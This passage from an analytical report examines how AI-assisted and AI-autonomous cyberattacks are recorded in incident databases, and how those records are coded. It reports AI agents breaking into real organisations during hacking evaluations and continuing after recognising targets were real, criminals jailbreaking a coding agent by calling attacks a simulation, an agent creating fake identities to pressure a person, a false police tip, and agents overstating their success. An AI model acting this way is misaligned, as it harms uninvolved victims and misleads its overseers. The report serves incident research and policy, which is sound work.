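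Two weeks earlier, another security company, CloudSEK, had published findings about two exposed servers belonging to a Gentlemen affiliate known as Azazel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* describes two methods of attack. In one, Azazel collected passwords and keys from exposed code repositories. In the other, he spent weeks inside a medical-imaging company's systems and took 6 terabytes of data. CloudSEK confirmed that he had used an AI coding assistant in the second attack to send commands to a compromised machine. A record covering all of Azazel's attacks should therefore not apply the AI label to every victim. Dataset compilers should also check whether Azazel appears in SOCRadar's material before counting SOCRadar's and CloudSEK's discoveries as separate cases.

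The evidence about Aur0ra, a newer ransomware gang, has had more outside scrutiny. Gambit, a security company in Tel Aviv, found a server the gang had accidentally exposed and reviewed 28 sessions between its hackers and an AI agent in the coding tool Cursor. CloudSEK also studied data from the server. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, reports that Reuters read parts of the chats itself and identified six of the victims, including a German garage door maker and a Scottish agency that vets helicopter landing sites. None of the six responded to Reuters’ questions.

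The hackers told the agent that the attacks were part of a simulation. They gave short orders, such as to find any working password, and the agent replied with technical advice and carried out hundreds of malicious operations. It refused a handful of times. Two security companies and Reuters could examine this material without relying on the AI provider, so the use of AI is better established than in many cases reported only by a provider. Reuters still could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether every breach led to data theft and extortion.

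Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched attacks as they happened. From about 2 October 2026, he found roughly two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program for running AI agents, that people were using maliciously. Reuters' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes the busiest user, a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of tactical instructions and directed them at online shops in four countries. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites from 25 September to mid-October and compromised over 100. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours.

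AI clearly seems to have run these attacks on its own, although a person had chosen the targets. The number of victims is less certain because Fagerland and Reuters worked from the agents' activity records, and agents can overstate their success, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 operation. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine maker Cummins said it was investigating. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site carried only product support information. Someone compiling a dataset could record "over 100 compromised" as NorForge's finding and add the number of victims that have confirmed an incident.

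Exposed servers also give a skewed picture of criminals who use AI, because those who secure their servers or delete their chats leave investigators nothing to review. The logs are good evidence of what the careless attackers did, but not of how common such attacks are.

### Whether AI made a difference

To measure what AI adds to an attack, a researcher would need to compare the same or very similar attackers working with and without it against comparable targets. None of the cases above provides this comparison, though some come closer than others.

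The hacker whose files reached OALABS seems the least likely to have managed without AI. He left a folder of his tools on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner passed it to the researchers. It contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which his instructions were vague and full of typing errors. He pasted in lists of addresses and asked for reconnaissance. Claude then looked for publicly documented flaws, wrote code to exploit them and extracted data. He breached at least 14 companies this way, and asked Claude to rank his victims by how much ransom they might pay.

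Those prompts don't look like the work of an expert. But a beginner can break into some badly maintained systems with ready-made hacking tools, which existed long before AI agents. It also isn't clear whether AI helped him break into the server where he kept his tools. AI may have made no financial difference either, because SlashGear reports no evidence that any of the attacks made money. He reached a machine whose bitcoin wallet held about $4 million, but the file with the keys was encrypted.

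In the Aur0ra case, Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" by sparing the hackers manual work. He had read the sessions, so his estimate is more reliable than a general impression. But he had no record of the same hackers doing the same work without the agent, and his range is closer to a guess than a measurement.

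The Cairn case is stronger evidence about scale. At 23 hours each, the 100 successful intrusions took 2,300 hours of work. Since about three weeks is only 504 hours, the agents must have worked on several sites at once, and one person could not have done the same work by hand. Fagerland put the cost of the AI at roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful hack. But criminals have long scanned thousands of websites for a known flaw with ordinary software, which may cost even less. A fair test would compare the agents with that software on the same 1,200 sites. Fagerland's observations suggest that the agents would find some flaws that a simple scanner would miss. In one case, they failed to get in through a company's main application, searched for related systems, and found a subtle weakness in a control panel after hours of trial and error.

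AI's contribution is harder to identify when the attackers are already skilled. CloudSEK rated Azazel's skill in the medical-imaging attack well above that of the usual affiliate, so he might have succeeded without the coding assistant. GTG-1002 was well resourced, and Anthropic gives no figures for the group's earlier campaigns to compare with this one. The hours Claude spent on a task can't replace that comparison, because an experienced hacker might have needed more or less time.

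Anthropic makes a much broader claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the company believes AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The 14 breaches by an apparent beginner fit this view, but Azazel's weeks of expert work count somewhat against it. Anthropic's cases can't settle the question, because they are the most notable ones it has found and "aren't typical misuse", as the company acknowledges in a report by WDBO. An attacker who got nothing useful from Claude would probably not be among them.

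Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a difference. In August 2025, Google's Heather Adkins said she hadn't "seen anybody find something novel" with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*. Her remark predates the reports on GTG-1002 and the exposed servers. Even if it were still true, attackers could benefit from AI without finding anything new. The beginner, for example, relied on flaws that others had already published.

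Phishing is easier to study because researchers can send different messages to similar people. Mehta and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written phishing messages, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. The same percentages appear in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an experiment with 101 participants by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. There, the 12% was for generic messages, and messages that human experts had tailored to each recipient also reached 54%. AI therefore matched the experts while taking much less human time. The 54% and 12% alone make AI look over four times as persuasive, but much of the gap may come from tailoring the messages.

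Aur0ra's records might allow a similar comparison for break-ins. The recovered chats run from 8 April to 21 May 2026, and the gang has claimed at least 20 victims, but CloudSEK didn't say which of them the hackers attacked with AI's help. If investigators could date each intrusion and identify the ones that involved the agent, they could compare how long the gang's break-ins took with and without it. They would still have to account for differences in how difficult the targets were and for the hackers' growing experience.

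## Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered

Records of cyberattacks usually have a field for the attacker. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of at least nine organisations that nobody had meant them to attack, so it was unclear what compilers should enter in that field. Most of these agents were being tested on their hacking skills. People had told them to attack something, but they broke into real companies instead of the simulated targets.

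### The main cases

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with a test called ExploitGym, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the research model was mainly responsible for the break-in.

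SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because a story about a model hacking a partner also advertises the model's capabilities. That was sensible in July, but the case is now better corroborated than most. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, outside researchers published a technical reconstruction on 25 September, and OpenAI said it was consistent with activity it was already investigating.

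On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, as Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports. All three happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic conducted these evaluations with Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models' hacking skills. The AI Incident Database has a record for each break-in:

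- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company whose domain matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
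- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the host was real.

Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google cases. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a model had hacked another company during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular told the Associated Press that the cause was the test-environment problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The four break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models may therefore stem from one faulty set-up, and they aren't fully independent evidence of how often such accidents happen. On 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

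In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on a research task, not a hacking test, when it gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June. The service is a public portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

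In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, ran a security challenge 122 times with agents using several models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers, found that some of the agents had targeted real people and organisations, and contained the incident within about an hour. The case was public by 5 August, the date of OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). On 23 October, Anthropic published its own review of what appears to be the same case, reporting that Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware for a code repository. Someone compiling a dataset from news dates could easily enter this case twice.

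### Disclosure lags

The table lists the cases by event date where known. Most dates are from the Associated Press. The table also includes a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website, and failed attempts on a Canadian government site.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, three companies | May 2026 | Not given | 18 September, by Google | 110 to 140 days |
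| Library and Archives Canada (attempts) | 28 May and 9 June | Not given | 28 September, by Transluce | 123 and 111 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not given | 24 September, by Albanese | 98 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: in the week of 13 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Not given | 9 October, by Anthropic | 83 days |
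| AISI's evaluation | By 28 July | 28 July, by AISI | By 5 August, by AISI | At most 8 days after discovery |
| Claude, three organisations | Not given | By 30 July, in Anthropic's review | 30 July, by Anthropic | Unknown |
| Meta's model, one company | Not given | Not given | 5 August, by Meta | Unknown |

Of the five cases with an event date, Hugging Face has by far the shortest lag before public disclosure. It is also the only one of the five in which the victim is known to have noticed the attack and announced it. The other four took between 83 and 140 days to become public. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that disclosure is much slower when it depends on a developer or an outside researcher reviewing old activity.

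The start date of the Hugging Face incident varies by source. The AI Incident Database inferred 11 July from Hugging Face's account of the intrusion. OpenAI dates the start of the relevant events to 8 July, which would lengthen the two lags to 8 and 13 days. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, puts the start around 9 July.

OpenAI's discovery date is harder to settle. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. But a monitoring tool had already flagged unusual activity in its research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal server, which OpenAI now attributes to the agents. If these warnings count as discovery, it came before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some of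 the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The best date for a table like this one is 20 July, when OpenAI connected the activity to the victim, with the earlier warnings in a note.

Most of the other cases lack a public discovery date, so it isn't clear whether the developer was slow to notice or slow to tell anyone. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach. He was clearly right if OpenAI found it in June, but if OpenAI found it in September, while reviewing its agents' past use of the internet, the complaint should be about its monitoring. Any legal duty to report that starts at discovery would also depend on the discovery date.

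The lags also change the apparent order of events. MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests* calls Hugging Face the first publicly reported case, but Gemini's three break-ins, the Canadian attempts and the Medicare breach all happened earlier. A chart by disclosure date would show the problem starting in July, at least two months late. The AI Incident Database dates Anthropic's three cases to 30 July, the day of the announcement, so lags calculated from that field would be zero.

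### Who goes in the "actor" field

Recording the model as the actor identifies most directly what carried out the attack, and it lets researchers compare models. But the model can be hard to identify. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, one of them an unreleased prototype that the AI Incident Database lists as "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model". A report linked from the database's record of the attack describes a swarm of 700 agents. These were copies of the same two models, so counting each agent as an actor would be like counting every computer in a botnet as a separate criminal. Recording the model also doesn't identify who could answer questions about the attack, pay compensation or change the test environment.

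The developer has a stable name and trained the behaviour in question. Eryk Salvaggio, an AI researcher quoted by Bitdefender, objects to saying that the models "went rogue", because this leaves out OpenAI's decision to remove safeguards and run the tests on a machine with a network connection. A record listing only the model would also leave this out. But OpenAI did try to isolate the agents. In its first statement, OpenAI said that they could use the network only to install software packages, through an internal service. A record should therefore include the failed isolation, without implying that OpenAI gave the agents open internet access.

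Listing only the developer would be misleading when somebody else ran the agent. AISI chose the conditions of its own evaluation, and Trajectory Labs used a Google model to run the agents that targeted Epoch AI. In Incident 1642 in the AI Incident Database, a man's personal agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking software and removed another member from a waiting list. Anthropic developed the model, but the man gave the agent its task. Counting incidents by developer also penalises companies that look for problems. Felony Bench, a satirical website, attributed eight cases each to Anthropic and OpenAI and one to Meta, according to MENA Startup Digest. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have a lower count.

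An evaluator such as Irregular may be responsible for the mistake that made an attack possible, but calling it the attacker would be inaccurate. The actor in a security database is normally somebody who wanted to harm the victim or profit from the attack, and nobody at Irregular is known to have wanted either.

Compilers would do better to split the field into separate entries for the model, its developer, whoever ran it and any human attacker, and to enter "none known" for the last. They should also record the model's instructions, because these can differ even between cases from the same set of tests. The people who tested Opus 4.7 mistakenly directed it at a real company by giving it a fictional target whose domain belonged to that company. Nobody had directed Mythos 5 at the 15 systems that ran its package. The Opus 4.7 case is therefore partly a human targeting error, at least until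 the model recognised that the company was probably real and continued.

It would also be worth recording whether an agent recognised that its target was real, and what it did next. Opus 4.7 kept attacking, while Anthropic's research model stopped. This information is similar to what a court would want to know about a person's intent, but less certain. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that AISI could not yet establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

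### Cyberattack, accident or safety failure

People have categorized these events in several ways. The software developer Simon Willison files them on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks", including the Google case (Willison, 2026). OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. In the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the software behind the OECD's monitor attributes the attack to a "malfunction" during testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats such events as possible loss of control and proposes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep AI under control).

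Most of these labels are compatible because they describe different things. "Cyberattack" describes what happened to the victim, "accident" describes what the people in charge intended, and "misaligned" describes why the agent did it. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion whether or not anyone intended it. An event can therefore be a cyberattack, an accident and a safety failure at once, and a database that allows only one type per event will lose information. If a compilation of cyber incidents has room for only one, "cyberattack" is the best choice, provided that another field records that no human ordered the attack.

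"Malfunction" is the weakest of the labels because it suggests that something in the model broke. In OpenAI's case, the agents were pursuing their assigned task by means the company hadn't intended. The word also doesn't fit well when testers left a connection open. Lowenstein Sandler points out that no agent escaped a sandbox in AISI's case, since AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model providers' cyber safeguards. A compilation could instead record whether the agent got out of an isolated environment, had access through somebody's mistake or had access by design. That would separate the OpenAI, Irregular and AISI cases without requiring a judgment about what went wrong inside a model.

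The Philadelphia tip belongs in a list of unexpected behaviour by agents, but it wasn't a cyberattack. Claude filled in a form that any visitor could use, and the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The model deceived somebody, or tried to, but it didn't break into anything. The behaviour OpenAI disclosed on 25 September was also unexpected but not a cyberattack, since its agents had read public information on the websites of two US agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

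### Breaches during tests

A dataset could reasonably leave out everything that happens during a test. Developers switch off safeguards to find the limits of what a model can do, so the results don't show how the product behaves for customers. OpenAI says the models in the Hugging Face incident lacked the protections of its released products, and that it never intended to release the research model. Counting these events together with attacks on customers could make the products look more dangerous than they are.

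But the victims were real and had not agreed to take part, which is the main difference from red-team exercises, where companies attack their own systems. A break-in at a company that has never heard of the test harms it in much the same way as any other break-in. These cases should count as incidents, with a separate field for the setting so that anyone studying released products can exclude them. The field would also be useful for the Medicare breach, where the agent was doing research and nobody was testing its hacking skills.

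Researchers can calculate an incident rate for tests if the total number of runs is known. Anthropic found three incidents in roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Compilations rarely have a comparable rate for attacks by criminals. Anthropic's rate isn't the chance that an agent with internet access will attack a stranger, because it is unclear how many of those runs could have reached the internet.

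### How three compilations handle these cases

The agent cases fit easily into the AI Incident Database because its definition requires only that an AI system was implicated in harm or near harm. The database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed parties, but none for the actor. The Hugging Face record lists OpenAI in all three roles, which is accurate because OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own research infrastructure. The agents also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a second technology company. The record doesn't list that customer as a harmed party, although one of its linked reports is about the customer.

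The deployer field is less satisfactory because it mixes deliberate attackers with organizations that didn't intend an attack. It lists Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs because they ran the agents, but it also lists ransomware gangs and Storm-0940, a hacking group linked to China. Anyone who used the field to find out who attacks with AI would therefore count AISI, a British government institute, as an attacker. An extra field for whether the deployer meant to attack the victim would fix this. The database also has three records for Anthropic's three break-ins but only one, Incident 1700, for Google's three, so counting records would make Anthropic's cases look three times as numerous.

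*AI Hacking Incidents* describes its subject as cyberattacks "where attackers used AI". Read literally, this excludes the Hugging Face attack, because no attacker was using the agents. The attack qualifies only if the agents themselves count as the attackers. The site's evidence grades would work under either reading, since OpenAI and Hugging Face have both confirmed that AI carried out the attack. Its autonomy levels would not separate such cases from attacks that people ordered, since an agent can run "on its own" in both. The site could fix this by stating whether its rule covers attacks without a human attacker and marking any that it includes.

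Hackmageddon keeps rogue agents on a separate dashboard, so they don't get lost among the thousands of ordinary attacks in Passeri's other timelines. The dashboard has charts for the AI company, agent, technique and entry point but none for a human attacker, so incidents without one still fit. An event involving several companies counts once for each, and agents are listed by model or product name, so the swarm at Hugging Face would count as two agents at most. However, the "AI company" category doesn't distinguish between the company that developed the model and the one that ran the test. The dashboard also includes any agent that exceeded its mandate, so an agent that deleted its owner's files would qualify even if no cyberattack took place.

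The OECD's monitor has no editors to decide what belongs together, so it can split one attack across several entries or combine unrelated events in one. It has at least five entries for the Hugging Face attack. The first is from 21 July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed and added the dates of the attack. Two entries from 28 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), cover newly reported victims. The last, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is from 6 August. The monitor's entry on AISI's tests combines unrelated events involving Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

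### An attribution that stayed open

On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents made what the research lab Transluce calls "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on the website of Library and Archives Canada. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents were retrieving historical divorce records. Transluce said it couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

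The AI Incident Database's title for the case, Incident 1731, appropriately mentions only "AI Agents", but the record lists "OpenAI AI agents" among the systems involved. The database marks such entries as alleged, but it does the same in the Hugging Face record, where OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. Anyone who downloads only the fields therefore cannot tell that OpenAI's involvement is admitted in the Hugging Face case but inferred in Incident 1731 from a resemblance that Transluce itself considered inconclusive.

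The record could name OpenAI as the suspected source, cite Transluce and give the date of the assessment, so that an editor can revise it later. Leaving the case out until somebody confirms the source would omit attempts that happened regardless of who ran the agents, while listing OpenAI without qualification would add to its count on weak evidence. The Hugging Face record would have needed the same treatment between 16 and 21 July, when the victim had announced the attack but OpenAI had not yet come forward.

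By late November, the database included more cases whose origin was uncertain. It lists the agents that used exposed credentials to take data from Alibaba's mapping service as "Tencent-linked", and "OpenAI-Linked" agents as ones that "may have contributed" to a partial outage of a Wikimedia data service. The title of the record on agents that accessed personal and confidential records at Indian organisations doesn't name a developer. A high record number doesn't mean that an event is recent, since Incident 1799, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites, dates from September. The latest of these cases with a known event date is still the one at Epoch AI in late October.

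## How an event becomes a record

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event has to pass six filters before it appears in a public incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. That record has to reach a person who reports it, the database's editors or software have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

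Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for these filters, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI-related attacks. The table uses invented rates to show how the filters combine. Each rate applies only to events that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Invented pass rate | Events left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 |
| Recognition of AI's part | 20% | 100 |
| Recording | 80% | 80 |
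| Disclosure | 25% | 20 |
| Capture by the database | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 80% | 8 |

Only eight of the 1,000 attacks become records, although four of the six filters each let through at least half of the events. Even if 90% of events passed each filter, only about 53% would pass all six. The number of records is also proportional to each filter's pass rate, so if victims recognised AI twice as often, the same 1,000 attacks would produce 16 records.

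Different kinds of attack tend to go unrecorded for different reasons. Most AI-written phishing is probably never recognized as AI-related, since victims seldom know whether a model wrote the message, while theft of model weights is more likely to be missed because no one detects it. Misuse that an AI company finds in its own logs has been both detected and recognized as AI-related, but it becomes public only if the company chooses to disclose it.

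The filters also tend to favour the same events. A large company in an English-speaking country is more likely than a small firm elsewhere to keep good logs, hire investigators and attract reporters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to be included when the harm is sudden, novel and unmistakably AI-related and the victim is vocal. It is least likely to be included when the harm is slow, the field is unregulated and the people responsible have reasons to keep quiet. The records are therefore not a random sample of what happened, and a larger database built from the same kinds of sources would have much the same gaps.

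### Search and inclusion

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to find events and decide which ones belong. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, by Mengesha and colleagues' count. Of those submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, so the interests and languages of a fairly small group have a large effect on what enters the database. Most contributors come across an article and submit it. Some use keyword alerts, or translation software to search in other languages. Editors then check whether a submission describes a distinct incident.

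The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) starts with a commercial news service that groups articles about what seems to be the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. At the same count, AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times the AIID's total. Part of the difference is that AIM's software can process far more news than 123 volunteers can, and part is that AIM counts some events more than once.

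The repetition occurs partly because AIM processes the news in a rolling four-day window and may treat related articles that appear further apart as separate events. If a company discloses a break-in on 1 March, a customer announces on 12 March that it lost data too, and somebody sues in June, AIM could create three entries for one break-in. An AIID editor would normally add the later articles to the existing record.

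The window probably explains some of AIM's repeated entries for the Hugging Face attack, but two of them have the same date, so it can't be the only cause. A longer window would reduce the splitting but might also make the software merge more unrelated events, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Software also lets in stories that aren't about a single event, which Mengesha and colleagues call "composite narratives". These include trend pieces, explanations of a pattern and accounts of weaknesses that might cause harm. An example from cybersecurity is the annual CrowdStrike report that AIM lists as an incident.

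### Removing duplicates

Mengesha and colleagues show how much these problems can inflate a count. They used a language model to search both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 77 matching entries in AIM for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates. For 2024, eight entries were reduced to one case. The raw matches therefore rose almost tenfold between the two years, while the cases rose from one to three.

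This topic may have more duplicates than average, because lawsuits kept the same few cases in the news for months. A software attack with two days of coverage would probably produce fewer. But prominent cyber incidents also lead to lawsuits, investigations and follow-up disclosures, so an analyst who downloads AIM's cyber entries should expect to remove duplicates too.

The AIID also needed cleaning, though less. Its 12 matches for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite narratives. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each record covered, for a total of between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that came from two composite narratives, one of them about OpenAI's statistics on its users. A field for the number of victims can therefore distort a total more than a few duplicate records can, unless coders leave it blank for stories that aren't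 about particular events.

One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, founded the AIID, so he had a stake in the comparison. But the AIM figures come from a procedure that others can repeat, and the paper also criticises the AIID, whose editors sometimes group related events under one title.

Removing duplicates across databases is harder because the databases don't share identifiers. GTG-1002, for example, has different identifiers in the AIID, MITRE's ATT&CK and AIM. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each AI security incident a unique label and creating a body to oversee the labels, as the CVE programme does for software flaws. Until such a system exists, anyone combining databases has to match records by victim, date and description. This is difficult when the victim is anonymous and one database uses the date of the attack while another uses the date it was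 reported.

### Coding schemes

A coding scheme is the list of fields in a record and the rules for filling them in. Security teams have used one called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, since well before anyone compiled AI incidents. It grew out of Verizon's annual breach studies and describes every incident by four elements:

- The actor is whoever caused the incident. VERIS distinguishes outsiders, insiders and business partners.
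- The action is what the actor did, such as hacking, installing malware, deceiving somebody or making an error.
- The asset is what the action affected, for example a server, a laptop or a person.
- The attribute is the security property that the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Wang's deletion of his employer's AI models is easy to code this way. The actor was an insider, the action was misuse of his access, the asset was a storage cluster, and the attribute was availability. None of the four elements records whether AI was involved, so anyone compiling a dataset of AI incidents would have to add a field for that. The actor categories (outsider, insider and partner) also don't distinguish a person from an AI agent.

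VERIS includes a public dataset as well as a scheme. *Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity* (Atapour-Abarghouei, McGough and Wall, 2020) reports that the dataset had more than 8,000 incidents in 2020, but was limited in detail and quality because the project's own team and a few partners had supplied most of the data.

MITRE's ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of steps. Each step has a tactic, which is what the attacker wanted to achieve, and a technique, which is how the attacker did it. In the PoisonGPT exercise, for example, obtaining and altering a public model belongs to resource development, the tactic of gathering what an attack needs. Uploading the altered copy was a way to gain initial access to other people's systems.

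A sequence like this helps a defender more than VERIS's four elements do, because it shows several points where someone could have stopped the attack. It is less useful for counting, because it doesn't include how much an attack cost, how many people it affected or when the victim noticed. Two records may also list the same techniques even though one describes a laboratory test and the other a disaster.

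Bieringer and colleagues propose a reporting scheme specifically for attacks on AI systems. They asked 12 people who work in AI testing, security, governance or market oversight what a report should contain, and combined the answers with the fields of existing databases and model cards (fact sheets that developers publish about their models). The second version of their paper lists 28 fields in four groups, plus space for comments and links to related incidents.

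| Group | Number of fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 4 | Reporter, organisation, date |
| The AI system | 11 | Model version, stage of development or use, intended use, origin of data, weights and code |
| The incident | 9 | Whether it was a test or a real attack, root cause, malicious intent, type of attack, who had access, security measures in place |
| Consequences | 4 | Broken regulations, harm, loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether other systems are at risk |

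Several of these fields would solve problems in existing databases. One separates attacks found in tests from attacks on deployed systems, which would have made it much easier to count the real cases in the British government's list. The intent field requires evidence that somebody caused the incident on purpose, so a coder could enter the ByteDance intern's admitted interference without determining his motive. The coder would enter the stage as development and record under access that the intern could reach colleagues' programs on a shared cluster.

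The ByteDance case also shows the scheme's main practical weakness, which is that it relies on details a company may not disclose. ByteDance has not published the model versions, the source of the weights or the code libraries involved, so an outsider would have to leave much of the second group blank. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may regard such details as trade secrets and suggest a trusted third party as one possible solution. They also expect complaints that more than 25 questions are a burden, but they describe the list as an ideal and are open to a shorter one. A compiler who works from news reports could start with the fields on testing, intent, access and harm, since public sources can sometimes answer those.

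The scheme doesn't handle AI agents or systems with several models, and it has no field for the attacker's identity. Both gaps matter more now than in 2024, and both would leave a record of the Hugging Face attack incomplete.

### One case in full: the Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, purportedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting the message after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud when they checked with head office.

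Hong Kong police described the case in early February without naming the company. A police officer said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems.

This case is one of the best-known examples of AI-enabled fraud, and both the police and the victim have spoken about it. Two careful coders could still produce quite different records of it.

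| Field | A reasonable entry | How another coder might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | February, when the police announced it |
| Victim | Arup | Also the employee, and the executives whose likenesses the fraudsters copied |
| Kind of event | AI-enabled attack | Fraud, and outside a list of cyber incidents |
| Number of incidents | One | 15, if each transfer counts separately |
| Actor (VERIS) | Outsider, otherwise unknown | Organised crime, judging by the planning and the five accounts |
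| Action (VERIS) | Deception with an invented story | Phishing, because the approach began with a message |
| Asset (VERIS) | A person who handles payments | The company's bank account |
| Attribute (VERIS) | Integrity, because the transfers were fraudulent | None, because nobody got into Arup's systems |
| Techniques (ATLAS) | Collecting footage, generating deepfakes, phishing, causing financial loss | Impersonation instead of phishing, or no ATLAS entry because nobody attacked an AI system |
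| AI's part | Fake voices added to real footage | Fake faces and voices, as many news reports describe it |
| Level of autonomy | AI assisted a human | Unlikely to differ |
| Loss | HK$200 million | $25 million or $25.6 million, or less if the coder subtracts any money recovered |
| Evidence | Confirmed | A lower grade, because the police officer gave only his belief about how AI was used |
| AI system attacked (Bieringer and colleagues) | None | Unlikely to differ |

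Some of these differences hardly matter. Rounding the loss to $25 million changes a total by about 2%, and an analyst can merge the two words for deception. The attribute matters much more, because a coder who decides that Arup did not lose confidentiality, integrity or availability may conclude that there was no security incident and leave one of the largest known deepfake frauds out of the dataset. Written instructions on how to code a fraudulent transaction could settle the question.

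Bieringer and colleagues' scheme for attacks on AI systems hardly fits a deepfake fraud. They deliberately leave out attackers' own use of AI, so the 11 fields about the targeted system would stay empty. ATLAS fits a little better because it includes techniques for making and using deepfakes. A compilation that covers both stolen models and deepfake frauds therefore needs either two sets of fields or a short common set with extra fields for each kind of event.

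### How far coders agree

Compilers can measure disagreement by having two people code the same records independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of records on which they agree, but this can look impressive when most answers are the same anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

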